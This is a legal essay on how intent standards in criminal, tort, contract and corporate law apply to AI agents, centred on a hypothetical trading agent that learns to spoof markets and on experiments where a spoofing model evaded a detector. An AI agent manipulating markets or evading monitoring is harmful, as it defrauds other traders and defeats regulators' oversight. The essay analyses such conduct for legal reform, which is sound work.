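# Legal standards of intent and AI agents that act with purpose but without minds

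## Legal intent, AI agents and the gap between them

In law, intent is the state of mind with which a person acts or brings about a result. Many wrongs require it. A shopper who leaves with an unpaid coat over her arm commits theft if she meant to take it, but not if she forgot it was there, even though her actions look the same in both cases. An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own means with little human direction. AI agents now trade, negotiate and write software, and some of what they do would be a crime or a civil wrong if a person did it with the required state of mind. Most lawyers deny that an AI agent has a state of mind. If they are right, a rule that depends on intent may not apply when an agent causes harm that no human chose.

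### How the criminal law grades mental states

Lawyers call the mental part of a crime *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind", and they grade it chiefly because some offenders are more to blame than others. For example, someone who kills through recklessness rather than on purpose usually commits manslaughter, which carries a lighter sentence than murder. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, adds that the search for intent separates deliberate outcomes from accidents.

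The best-known American scheme comes from the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures. The Code is not itself law, but according to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022), it has influenced American criminal law most through its provisions on mental states, which some legislatures adopted nearly word for word. The New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability* is an example.

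Section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code* distinguishes purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Justice Elena Kagan illustrated the first two in *Borden v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court case. A driver who steers straight at a neighbour he hates, wanting to hit him, acts with purpose, because hitting the man is his "conscious object". A getaway driver who sees a pedestrian in the road and keeps going acts with knowledge, because he is aware that a collision is practically certain, even though he would prefer a clear road. Courthouse News, reporting on the same case, quoted the example of a driver who injures a child without having known to a practical certainty that he would. That driver is reckless if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" and doing so deviates grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. A driver who never notices the school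 sign or the children on the pavement is negligent if he should have been aware of the risk and his failure to see it falls grossly short of a reasonable person's care.

As summarised in The ALI Adviser's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code*, Kagan's opinion ranked recklessness and negligence below purpose and knowledge because they involve too little concern about a risk of injury. Proof of purpose is enough where an offence requires only knowledge, and proof of either is enough where it requires recklessness. If the definition of an offence doesn't specify a mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness. Where an offence requires "intent", the Code takes the word to mean purpose, the highest level.

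Most of these definitions depend on awareness, which matters for AI agents. Purpose requires a *conscious* object, knowledge requires someone who *is aware*, and recklessness requires *conscious* disregard. Only negligence is an objective standard, meaning that it compares conduct with that of a reasonable person, regardless of what the actor thought. Read literally, then, the Code's three higher levels cannot apply to anything that lacks awareness. The Code also defines an "act" as a bodily movement. Yet its definition of "person" includes corporations where relevant, and a corporation has neither a body nor awareness, so the Code already covers some actors that a literal reading would exclude.

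### Intent in tort and contract

Tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, defines intent more broadly. A person intends a result in tort if he desires it or believes that it is substantially certain to follow. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) quotes the American Law Institute's commentary that the law treats someone who knows what will result and goes ahead as if he had wanted it. Kagan's getaway driver therefore acts knowingly under the Model Penal Code and intentionally in tort. English criminal law has a similar idea called oblique intent. In Ashton's example, a man puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He does not want to kill the passengers, but he knows that they are virtually certain to die if the bomb explodes, and that can be enough for murder.

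Contract law depends even less on a person's actual state of mind. Gervais and Nay illustrate this in *The Phantom Agent* with the Virginia case of *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), in which a man signed a paper selling his farm and later protested that he had been joking. The court held him to the sale because of what his words and conduct reasonably conveyed to the buyer, whatever he privately intended. American legislatures have since extended this approach to machines. A Connecticut statute that Ayres and Balkin cite allows two "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no individual knew of the terms. On Gervais and Nay's account, the decision to use the system supplies whatever intent the law needs.

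AI agents cause little trouble for intent in contract law, where outward signs of intent were always enough. They cause more in tort, since even "substantially certain" describes somebody's belief, though an injured person can often sue for negligence instead. They cause the most in criminal law and in the regulatory offences that resemble it, where intent is often what makes the conduct wrong.

### Agents, goals and the intentional stance

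Ordinary software can cause harm too, but a person usually chose the steps it follows. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of automated markets, contrasts older trading algorithms, which carried out human decisions, with current systems that make the decisions themselves. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, reserve the term "AI agent" for a more capable system, one that performs computer-based tasks as competently as a human expert. They concede that a less demanding definition is probably better for legal purposes. That seems right, because the problem of intent arises even with a fairly crude agent, which can find a route to its goal that nobody gave it.

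People who watch such a system find it hard to avoid saying that it wants and believes things. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended this habit and called it the intentional stance. One can predict a chess computer's moves from its physics, which is hopelessly laborious, or from its design, which requires the program's specification. Or one can assume that it wants to win and believes the pieces are where they are, and then predict the move a rational player with that goal and those beliefs would make. This last method is the only practical way to play against a good chess program, and it works whether or not the program has anything that deserves to be called belief.

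The success of the intentional stance does not settle whether an AI agent has a mind. Most legal writing on the subject assumes that today's agents lack minds, and so lack intentions in the human sense, though Ayres and Balkin add the qualification "at least the ones we currently have". Dennett's account leaves room to dispute this assumption, since he held that being a believer is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour the stance reliably predicts. Ashton assumes that intent does not need a human brain and could plausibly exist in an AI.

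Most proposals for reform can leave that argument open. A standard of reasonable conduct applies equally to an agent with hidden beliefs and to one with none. Gervais and Nay expressly do not claim that AI systems are conscious, because they regard legal intent as a tool for allocating responsibility, not a report on anyone's inner life. Courts convict corporations of crimes of intent without first deciding whether corporations have experiences. The premise matters more to anyone who wants to blame or punish the agent itself.

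### A trading agent that spoofs

In a hypothetical case, a firm obtains a trading agent from a developer and connects it to a futures exchange. One of the firm's traders gives the agent a single instruction, to maximise profit. After some weeks, the agent begins placing large buy orders and cancelling them before they fill. The orders make other traders think that demand is rising, the price rises, and the agent sells what it already holds at the higher price. Traders call this spoofing, and nobody at the firm or the developer suggested it.

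In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) shows experimentally that this can happen. The experiment put a simple learning agent into a simulated stock market with 1,010 other artificial traders. Ten of these were high-frequency traders that predicted prices from the list of waiting orders. The agent's reward was the dollar gain or loss each time it closed a position, minus a small charge for every request to the exchange. It could buy at once, bid slightly below the market price, refresh or cancel its bids, sell, or do nothing. Each of these actions is innocent by itself. The agent learned by trial and error over ten market days, updating its estimate of the long-term reward from each action in each situation. Byrd then watched it trade for ten more days.

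Byrd trained a detector to recognise spoofing, on a scale from 0 to 1, using the order histories of a trader hand-coded to spoof. A fixed honest strategy scored 0.000 and earned about $517 a day. A version of the learning agent that could neither place waiting bids nor cancel them also scored 0.000 and earned about $405 a day. With the full set of actions, the agent averaged 0.755, close to the 0.842 of a fixed strategy Byrd wrote to spoof, and its mean daily profit ranged from about $24,000 to $121,000 depending on order size. Most of the money came from the high-frequency traders. The agent occasionally suffered a catastrophic loss, which Byrd attributes to spoofing bids that filled by accident.

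The intentional stance describes this agent's behavior well, in that it "wanted" those bids to go unfilled. But the agent worked from a table of estimated rewards, which had no entry for what other traders believed and nothing resembling a plan to deceive them. Placing a bid had a high estimated reward because of what tended to happen next.

The experiment shows that an agent can arrive at spoofing unprompted, but not how often one would in a live market, because the detector had been trained on one style of spoofing in the same simulator and the simulated high-frequency traders were easy to fool. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025), which reviews several simulation studies, concludes that spoofing by trading agents "arises often", which looks too strong. One study in the review concerns a model that learned to disguise its spoofing as legitimate trading, but in similar work that Byrd describes,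 researchers deliberately trained the spoofing model to evade a detector.

### Whose intent?

The United States banned spoofing in 2010. The U.S. Code's *Prohibited transactions* makes it unlawful for "any person" to engage in spoofing, which it defines as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid ...". In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), the Seventh Circuit rejected a claim that this definition is unconstitutionally vague. Traders routinely and lawfully cancel orders, but placing an order is an offence if the trader already plans to cancel it before execution.

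Congress could have written the spoofing ban differently. The same paragraph of the statute contains two other bans, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets, issued guidance on all three in 2013. The CFTC interprets the ban on "violating" bids and offers, which means buying above the best available price or selling below it, as requiring no intent. Disrupting trade in the closing period requires at least recklessness. Spoofing requires more than recklessness, so reckless, negligent or accidental conduct is not enough. An agent can spoof a market inadvertently, which Byrd remarks a human trader could hardly do. Byrd infers from the guidance that such spoofing by an agent may not currently be a violation.

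Whose intent could satisfy the statute in the case of the firm's trading agent? The agent's conduct fits the definition best, but an algorithm is not a legal person and, as Ashton notes, cannot commit a crime. On the usual premise, it also has no intent. The trader who gave the instruction is a person, and he would be as guilty as anyone who commits a crime with a tool if he had chosen the agent as a means of spoofing. But he only asked for profit. If he watches the cancellations for a month, understands them and leaves the agent running, he can no longer plead ignorance, though it is less clear whether this amounts to an *intent* to cancel.

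The developer is less directly involved in the orders. It built a system that could place and cancel them and rewarded it for profit alone, and since Byrd's paper it is hard to call the outcome unforeseeable. Byrd also tested a remedy, feeding the detector's score back into the agent's training or its choice of actions, which brought the average score below 0.1 and left the agent with about a third of its profit. A developer who skipped such a step might be negligent, perhaps reckless, but under the CFTC's interpretation neither is enough for liability.

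That leaves the deployer, the firm that puts the agent to work. A firm is a legal person, but courts ordinarily find a corporation's intent in the people who act for it, and in this example none of them had that intent. A prosecutor also cannot simply charge one of them as an accomplice because, as Ashton points out, accomplice liability depends on someone else's crime, and the agent has committed none.

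The remaining answer is that nobody is responsible. The legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch coined the term "hard AI crime" for conduct like this, which would be criminal in a human but which no human instructed, and Ashton warns that it opens a responsibility gap. The problem extends beyond spoofing. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* describes learning agents that sustain collusive profits with no agreement, communication or intent, whereas cartel law usually requires an agreement. If we accepted the gap and treated such losses as bad luck, the firm would keep the proceeds of spoofing so long as it took care not to know about it. Ayres and Balkin worry that rules of intent might immunise the use of AI in this way.

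Scholars have proposed three kinds of answer. Ayres and Balkin would judge the people and firms behind the agent by objective standards, asking whether they designed, trained and supervised it with reasonable care. Gervais and Nay would let the law treat the agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to a principal, the person or firm the agent acts for. O'Keefe and colleagues would place legal duties on the AI agent itself and require its makers to design it to obey those duties, so that a trading agent told to maximise profit would refuse to spoof.

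## How courts infer purpose from conduct

Courts cannot observe a defendant's intent, so they infer it from what the defendant did. Much of the argument about AI agents depends on what such an inference establishes. Ashton quotes the trial judge in *Moloney*, an English murder case of the 1980s, who warned the jurors that they could not take the top off a man's head and look at his intent. They had to work it out from what he did, what he said and the circumstances.

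### From an act to a mental state

*Morissette v. United States* (1952), a leading American authority, held that when a crime requires intent, the jury must decide as a question of fact whether the defendant had it. A judge may not tell jurors that the law presumes intent from an act. Joseph Morissette had taken spent bomb casings that were rusting in heaps on government land and crushed them for scrap. He said he thought they were abandoned, but the trial judge treated the taking itself as proof of criminal intent. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed his conviction. Morissette certainly meant to take the casings, but the crime required an intent to deprive someone of property, and he had no such intent if he honestly believed they were abandoned.

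Justice Robert Jackson's opinion then described what a jury might have made of the evidence. Morissette knew the casings were on government property, never asked permission, and had an obvious interest in being believed. Jurors could have decided his story was an afterthought. They could also have noticed that the casings looked unwanted and that Morissette had a good character, took them openly, and admitted everything. Jackson would have accepted either verdict, so long as the jurors reached it themselves from all the circumstances.

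In the case of the shopper and the unpaid coat, the jurors begin with the undisputed fact that she walked out with it. They then compare the possible explanations, here theft and forgetfulness. Walking out fits both, so it proves very little. Other facts support theft to the extent that they are more likely if she meant to steal than if she forgot. Lawyers call such facts circumstantial evidence.

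Motive is usually weak evidence, since most people who want a coat don't steal one. Concealment is stronger evidence. A shopper who cut off the security tag in the fitting room is unlikely to have simply forgotten to pay. Openness has the opposite effect. Jackson quoted a Florida decision that an open taking, with no attempt to hide the property or deny the act, raises a strong presumption of innocence.

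Repeated conduct is evidence of purpose because it makes coincidence less believable. If a forgetful shopper walks out with unpaid goods once in a thousand visits, and her lapses are independent, the chance that she does so on three visits in a row is one in a billion. But the lapses may not be independent. A memory disorder would make all three likely, so a jury ought to hear medical evidence before inferring purpose.

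Adaptation to obstacles may be the strongest evidence of purpose. The shopper might see a guard at the main door and leave by a side exit, then find that exit locked the next day and go out through the loading bay. She keeps changing her route to reach the same result, which is hard to explain unless she was after that result.

Finally, jurors consider whether the evidence leaves room for an innocent explanation. In *R v Steane*, an English case of 1947, Steane was charged with doing acts likely to assist the enemy, with intent to assist the enemy. He said that he had acted under duress, to save his wife and children. Lord Goddard, the Lord Chief Justice, accepted that a jury may infer intent from the natural consequences of an act if the defendant offers no explanation. But if the evidence as a whole leaves jurors in doubt about his intent, they must acquit. Steane's explanation therefore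 changed what a jury could safely infer from his acts.

### The presumption of natural consequences

Judges long told juries that they could presume a person intends the natural and probable consequences of his acts. This presumption is reasonable for adults in general, since most can foresee the likely results of what they do. It becomes unreliable when a court applies it to someone who may not have foreseen those results.

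The House of Lords' *Director of Public Prosecutions v Smith* (1960) applied the presumption about as broadly as possible. Jim Smith was driving through Woolwich with stolen scaffolding clips in his car when Leslie Meehan, a police officer who knew him, told him to pull over. Smith accelerated instead. Meehan clung to the zigzagging car for about 130 yards, then fell under an oncoming vehicle and died. Smith told the police that he hadn't meant to kill Meehan but hadn't wanted him to find the goods. At his trial, he said that he had been frightened and that it all happened too quickly for him to think.

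Nobody suggested that Smith meant to kill, but in English law an intent to cause really serious injury is enough for murder. The trial judge told the jurors to convict if Smith must "as a reasonable man" have contemplated that serious harm was likely, and they convicted him. The Court of Criminal Appeal reduced the conviction to manslaughter, holding that the jury should have decided whether Smith himself realised the danger at the time.

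The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, restored the murder conviction. Lord Kilmuir, the Lord Chancellor, held that once the jury was sure of an unlawful and voluntary act aimed at someone, "it matters not what the accused in fact contemplated as the probable result". If the defendant was sane and capable of forming an intent, the only issue was whether an ordinary responsible person would have contemplated serious harm as the natural and probable result. Kilmuir took this principle from the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who had written that the test of foresight is what a person of reasonable prudence would have foreseen. Kilmuir thought the presumption of natural consequences was another way of applying the same test.

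One of Kilmuir's precedents, *R v Philpot* (1912), shows how much this could demand of a jury. A man had strangled his wife in a fit of temper, and the jurors reported that they unanimously believed he had not realised the consequences of what he was doing. The judge told them that a man is held to intend those consequences and sent them back, and they convicted him of murder.

*Smith* drew wide and severe criticism. Hansard (1960) records that the Home Secretary, R. A. Butler, told Parliament in November 1960 that he had no plans to amend the murder statute in response, but Parliament reversed *Smith* seven years later. Under section 8 of the *Criminal Justice Act 1967*, a court or jury is not bound to infer that a person intended or foresaw a result merely because it was a natural and probable consequence of his actions. It must decide from all the evidence whether he did intend or foresee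 it. Jurors may still infer intent from the consequences of an action.

### How much foresight is enough?

Section 8 made the defendant's own foresight the issue but did not specify how much foresight amounts to intent. In *Hyam* (1975), a woman had set fire to the house of her rival in love and killed the rival's children. The House of Lords upheld her murder conviction by three votes to two, but each judge in the majority used a different test. One required her to know that death or serious injury was highly probable, another that it was probable, and the third that there was a serious risk of it. *Moloney* tightened the standard in 1985, but suggested that judges ask juries about "natural" consequences without mentioning probability. This omission soon became a problem in *Hancock and Shankland*, where two striking miners had pushed a concrete block off a bridge to stop a colleague from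 getting to work, killing his taxi driver. The miners said they had only wanted to block the road and frighten their colleague. A jury convicted them of murder under the *Moloney* guidance, but the courts quashed the convictions.

The modern rule comes from the House of Lords' decision in *R v Woollin* (1998). Where a killer did not aim at death or serious injury, jurors may find that he intended it only if they are sure that such harm was a virtual certainty as a result of his actions, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that he realised this. In *Woollin*, a father lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son on to a hard surface, fracturing the boy's skull and killing him. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to hurt the child seriously. The trial judge told the jury that it could find intent if the father had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury.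 The House of Lords held that this blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and replaced his murder conviction with one for manslaughter.

Lord Steyn, who gave the main speech, accepted that this test lets some dangerous people escape a murder conviction. For example, a terrorist whose bomb kills a disposal expert may not have foreseen that death as virtually certain. Steyn replied that such a person can still be convicted of manslaughter, which can carry a life sentence.

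*Woollin* also changed one word of the standard direction to juries, replacing "infer" intention with "find" intention. The change was meant only to make the direction clearer, but it bears on a dispute about whether foresight of a virtual certainty is itself a kind of intention or only evidence from which jurors may infer it. Steyn seemed to favour the first view when he wrote that "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result". An academic commentary, *Woollin: More on Foresight and All That*, interprets *Moloney* as having treated foresight only as evidence, except for results that the defendant foresaw as morally certain. In 2003 the Court of Appeal considered the case of Matthews and Alleyne, who had thrown a youth from a bridge into a river. It held that the virtual certainty test is still a rule of evidence and that the trial judge had been wrong to treat it as a rule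 of law, but upheld the murder convictions because the error had caused no injustice.

### The constitutional limit in the United States

American courts reached a similar position through the Constitution. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court heard the case of David Sandstrom, an 18-year-old who had confessed to killing Annie Jessen. Montana had charged him with causing her death "purposely or knowingly". His lawyer argued that he had done neither, because of a personality disorder aggravated by alcohol, and two mental health experts testified about his state of mind. The judge told the jurors that "the law presumes that a person intends the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts". They convicted Sandstrom, and he received a 100-year sentence.

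Montana argued that jurors were free to ignore the instruction's presumption, or that Sandstrom could at least have defeated it by producing some contrary evidence. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It reasoned that a juror might reasonably have thought that she had to find intent once she found a voluntary act with ordinary consequences, or that Sandstrom had to prove he lacked intent. Either reading would have relieved the state of its duty to prove every element of the crime beyond a reasonable doubt.

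*Sandstrom* leaves jurors free to draw the inference themselves. The Court quoted its decision in *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), a price-fixing case in which companies had exchanged price information. The Court had said there that an effect on prices may well support an inference that the companies knew such an effect was probable, but that the jury must remain free to weigh other evidence before accepting it. A prosecutor could argue the same way from the effects of a trading strategy. *Sandstrom* also applies only where intent is an element of the crime, so a legislature can still define an offence that does not require intent.

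### Knowledge and wilful blindness

Civil courts face the same problem of proof, sometimes with defendants whose minds are hard to read. In *Garratt v. Dailey*, decided by the Washington Supreme Court in 1955, five-year-old Brian Dailey had moved a lawn chair just as Ruth Garratt was about to sit on it, and she fell and broke her hip. The court held that she did not need to show that he wanted to hurt her, or even to play a prank. It was enough if he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been. The trial judge then concluded that Garratt had already started to lower herself when Brian took the chair. Without any insight into how five-year-olds think, the judge inferred from this timing that Brian himself had known.

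A defendant may also deliberately avoid learning a fact. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, a manufacturer had copied a competitor's deep fryer from a sample bought in Hong Kong, which carried no American patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The U.S. Supreme Court treated this wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it, so recklessness and negligence are not enough.

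The doctrine of willful blindness partly addresses the case of the trading agent that spoofs. If an executive suspects that the agent's profits come from spoofing and orders staff to stop keeping its order logs, a court could treat him as knowing what the logs would have shown. If he never suspected anything, the doctrine does not apply, however careless he was. Even proof that he knew about the spoofing may not establish that he intended the orders to be canceled.

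### The Coscia trial

In the Seventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Michael Coscia* (2017), prosecutors had to prove a futures trader's intent largely from how his spoofing software worked. Coscia had commissioned two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, and ran them for about ten weeks in 2011.

In one round of copper futures trading, for example, Coscia's program placed a small order to sell five contracts at 32755, above the market price. It then placed large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750. Demand appeared to be rising, and the five contracts sold. The program then did the same in reverse, placing a small order to buy five contracts at 32750 and large sell orders, totalling 184 contracts, at 32770 and then 32765. The price dropped, the small order filled, and the program immediately cancelled the large ones. All this took about two-thirds of a second. The program repeated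 the process tens of thousands of times, placing more than 450,000 large orders and earning Coscia $1.4 million.

Coscia had cancelled nearly all of his large orders, and the issue was whether he intended to cancel them when he placed them. He argued that they were real orders, which anyone could have accepted while they stood, and pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders. This is a good objection to inferring intent from cancellation alone, because an honest high-frequency trader's record would look much the same. The prosecution therefore needed to identify features of his trading that honest traders did not share.

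| Measure | Coscia | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Large orders filled, Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% | 35.61% of his small orders |
| Large orders filled, Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% | About 52% of his small orders |
| Large orders open for more than one second | 0.57% | 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders |
| Average order size as a share of average trade size | 1,592% | 91% to 264% for other traders |

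Coscia's small orders on the Chicago exchange were about 445 times as likely to fill as his large ones. John Redman, a compliance director at the Intercontinental Exchange, testified that traders normally place orders of roughly one size with one cancellation rate. Coscia was the only trader his team looked at in that period who used two sizes with completely different cancellation rates. He also accounted for 96% of cancellations in Brent futures on the Intercontinental Exchange over two months.

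The programmer, Jeremiah Park, supplied the most direct evidence. He testified that Coscia had asked for programs that would act "like a decoy" and would "pump" the market. Park took this to mean that Coscia wanted other traders' algorithms to react. He designed the programs to keep the large orders from filling by cancelling them after a set time, usually milliseconds, when the small order had filled completely, or when the large order began to fill. The last condition is especially hard to reconcile with honest trading, since a trader who wants to buy 50 contracts has no obvious reason to withdraw as soon as someone sells him a few. When investigators asked Coscia about it, he replied that this was just how it was programmed. At trial he said that it reduced his risk and was common sense.

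Coscia compared his orders with lawful ones that also cancel automatically, such as the "fill-or-kill" order, which lapses unless it fills at once. The Seventh Circuit rejected the comparison because those orders are designed to trade if the right conditions arise, whereas Coscia's large orders were designed to avoid trading. It acknowledged that no single piece of evidence necessarily established spoofing, but held that the evidence as a whole allowed a rational jury to find the intent beyond reasonable doubt. It upheld his conviction and three-year prison sentence. Because an appeal court reviewing a verdict views the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution, *Coscia* does not establish that anyone with similar trading figures must be guilty.

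All of this was evidence about a person. Because Coscia had asked for the programs' rules, the jury could read them almost as his written plan. The court found that he intended to cancel the orders when he placed them. He did not decide separately on each of the 450,000 orders, many of which lasted only milliseconds, so the finding makes sense only if his earlier plan carried over to every order the software sent.

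A prosecutor could produce the same kind of table in a case against the firm with the trading agent. An agent that had learned to spoof might well show the same gap between its large and small orders and the same very short order lifetimes. But nobody could testify, as Jeremiah Park did, that someone had asked for a decoy, and no human would have written the rule for cancelling a partly filled order. The figures might still prove that the large orders served to move the price, but they would not identify anyone who had planned it.

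### Can jurors tell the mental states apart?

The jurors in *Coscia* had an unusually clear record. Experiments suggest that jurors struggle with finer distinctions between mental states. In *Sorting Guilty Minds* (2011), Shen, Hoffman and colleagues gave participants short scenarios in which a character causes harm, and varied the character's state of mind to match the levels of the Model Penal Code. Participants regularly distinguished purposeful, negligent and blameless conduct, even without the Code's definitions, but could not reliably tell knowing from reckless conduct. In *The Language of Mens Rea* (2014), Ginther, Shen and colleagues found that the wording was part of the difficulty, and that people sorted the cases better when the researchers changed it.

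Both studies tested whether people can classify a mental state described in a scenario. Real jurors have a harder task because they must first infer the mental state. The distinction that participants found difficult, between awareness of a risk and awareness of a near certainty, can separate murder from a lesser homicide. A spoofing case could also depend on it, given the CFTC's view that recklessness is not enough. If jurors have trouble making this distinction for a human, one should not expect them to do better with an AI agent.

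### Is conduct intent, or only evidence of it?

Courts reason from conduct in all of these cases, but the cases leave open how conduct relates to intent. Conduct might constitute intent, so that acting in a certain way is all the law means by the word, or it might only be evidence of a state of mind that could turn out to be absent.

*Smith* is the strongest judicial authority for the view that conduct constitutes intent, since Kilmuir held that the defendant's actual thoughts did not matter. Court practice also lends this view some support, because juries convict on outward facts alone and nobody checks the verdict against the defendant's mind. Ashton observes that the objective and subjective tests tend to become hard to tell apart, because the more obvious a consequence is, the harder it is to believe someone who denies foreseeing it. Gervais and Nay argue that even in criminal law the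 inquiry is whether the evidence supports placing the conduct in a category of blame, not whether the defendant had a particular experience. They cite *Morissette*, where the Supreme Court did not expect anyone to look into the defendant's mind.

That is a fair description of how juries work, but *Morissette* is an awkward authority for the larger claim that a voluntary act with ordinary consequences simply is intent. The Court reversed the conviction because the trial judge had let the act substitute for proof of intent. In *Sandstrom*, the Court rejected an instruction to presume intent from such an act, which would have been harmless if the act were itself intent. Ashton's paper gives a case that also counts against the claim. A long-range assassin fires from so far away that he will almost certainly miss, but if he hits, he has killed intentionally because he was trying to, even though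 death was not a probable consequence of his shot. The view that conduct is evidence of a mind seems clearly better as an account of present criminal law in England and the United States.

These cases do not, however, refute a more careful version of the opposing view, in which intent consists in the *whole* pattern of a person's behaviour, including what he says and how he would have acted if things had gone differently. All the evidence that might have helped Morissette or Sandstrom was itself outward, such as open behaviour, a candid admission or expert testimony about a disorder. On this view, juries would still have to consider all the evidence, and a presumption based on one act would still be wrong.

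Courts have not had to choose between this version and the evidential view when trying human beings, because every human defendant has a mind that the pattern can be evidence of. The choice matters for an AI agent that shows the whole pattern but, on the usual premise, has no mind. If the pattern constitutes intent, the trading agent's order records could prove that the agent itself intended to cancel. Under the evidential view, those records help a prosecutor only to the extent that they show what some person intended.

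## How the law attributes intent to corporations

Courts have convicted corporations of crimes of intent for more than a century, although a corporation has no mind of its own. They do this through rules of attribution, which treat one actor's conduct or state of mind as another's. The corporation is therefore the obvious precedent for an AI agent without a mind, and Gervais and Nay rely on it in their account of legal intent. It is also an awkward one, because nearly all the established rules begin with a human being who had the intent.

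### Respondeat superior

Federal courts in the United States use respondeat superior, under which an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit within the scope of their work. The rule comes from tort law, and the Supreme Court extended it to crime in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). The railroad's assistant traffic manager, Fred Pomeroy, had agreed to rebates for companies shipping sugar from New York to Detroit, so that they paid 18 cents per hundred pounds instead of the published 23. A federal statute prohibited such rebates. The railroad argued that a conviction would punish innocent shareholders. Justice William Day replied that the company had given its agents authority to set rates and had profited from how they used it. He added that corporations now handled nearly all interstate commerce, so exempting them from punishment would leave the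 government with no effective way to control that commerce.

To convict a corporation today, prosecutors must show that an employee committed the offence, with whatever mental state it requires, within the scope of his job and at least partly to benefit the firm. The firm can be convicted even if the employee was junior and it had forbidden what he did. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent at a hotel in Portland, Oregon, threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not pay into a fund for attracting conventions to the city. The Ninth Circuit upheld the company's conviction even though the agent's superiors had twice told him not to do this.

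*Corporate Criminal Law Is Too Broad* (2021) agrees with the usual criticism that a rule like this is too broad, but considers it a worse fault that the rule misses wrongs for which an organisation is responsible and no single employee is. Prosecutors can correct for breadth by declining to charge a firm over one disobedient clerk, but they cannot make up for the missed wrongs, because without a guilty employee they have no case to bring.

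The Commodity Exchange Act, which bans spoofing, has its own version of respondeat superior. The act of any "official, agent, or other person" acting for a corporation within the scope of "his employment or office" is also the corporation's act. The words around "agent" suggest that Congress meant people and firms, although trading software could be called an agent in everyday speech.

### Collective knowledge

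In a large firm, each employee may know only part of what makes the firm's conduct unlawful. Under the doctrine of collective knowledge, a court can combine what the employees know and attribute it to the firm. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer, James McDonough, withdrew more than $10,000 in cash from the bank, each time by handing a teller several cheques for smaller amounts. Federal law required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, but the bank didn't report these. The trial judge told the jurors that if one employee knew one facet of the reporting requirement, another knew a second facet and another a third, "the bank knows them all". The First Circuit approved the instruction, reasoning that companies divide their work into small parts and should not escape liability because the knowledge is divided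 too.

The offence also required the bank to have acted wilfully. The jurors could find wilfulness if an individual employee had deliberately failed to file, or if the bank as an organisation had shown flagrant indifference to its reporting duties. Neither finding depended on combining the mental states of innocent employees, so *Bank of New England* is weaker authority for pooled intent than people sometimes suppose. One employee's knowledge of the cheques and another's knowledge of the $10,000 limit can together make a complete picture, but it is much harder to see how several people's lawful intentions could add up to an unlawful one.

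Some courts reject the doctrine even for knowledge. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), the government alleged that a contractor advising the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had falsely certified that it had no conflicts of interest. The trial judge had allowed the jurors to pool what different employees knew. The D.C. Circuit set aside the finding that the company had knowingly made false claims, because the jury might have reached it even if no individual knew that any claim was false. The Fourth Circuit had earlier objected to proving fraud by combining the innocent knowledge of officials who might never have spoken to each other. Both were civil cases about false claims for government money, but the objection is at least as strong in a criminal trial. An employee who signs an untrue certificate in good faith has not lied, and neither has a colleague who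 knows of the conflict but not of the certificate.

### The directing mind in Britain

British courts traditionally asked, more narrowly, whether someone senior enough to count as the company itself had the required state of mind. The leading case on this identification doctrine is *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd v Nattrass* (1971). A Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price. When the marked-down packs ran out, an assistant restocked the shelf with ordinary ones and the manager failed to notice, so a pensioner had to pay the full price. The law gave Tesco a defence if it had taken proper precautions and the offence was the fault of "another person". The House of Lords held that the shop's manager was another person. Lord Reid located the company's mind in its board, its managing director and perhaps other superior officers, who speak and act as the company, and not in a manager who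 carries out their orders in one of several hundred shops.

*Tesco* concerned a manager's carelessness, but courts used the same test for crimes of intent, and the test made large companies very difficult to convict. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. A public inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company. The manslaughter prosecution of P&O European Ferries still failed in 1990, because the evidence could not establish that any one of its directing minds was guilty. A small building firm run by its owner has no such protection, because the law treats everything the owner knows as the firm's knowledge.

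Lord Hoffmann loosened the identification doctrine in *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995), a New Zealand case that went to the Privy Council in London. Two of Meridian's investment managers, Koo and Ng, had used its funds to buy a large stake in a public company without the board's knowledge. New Zealand law required any investor to disclose such a stake as soon as it knew that it held one. Hoffmann held that a court should ask whose knowledge the particular rule was meant to count as the company's. In this case, it was the knowledge of the person who had authority to make the purchase. Otherwise, a company could avoid disclosure if its board ignored its investments as much as possible. The test is sensible, but it still requires a person who knew, a company cannot always predict how a court will apply it, and English criminal courts used it cautiously.

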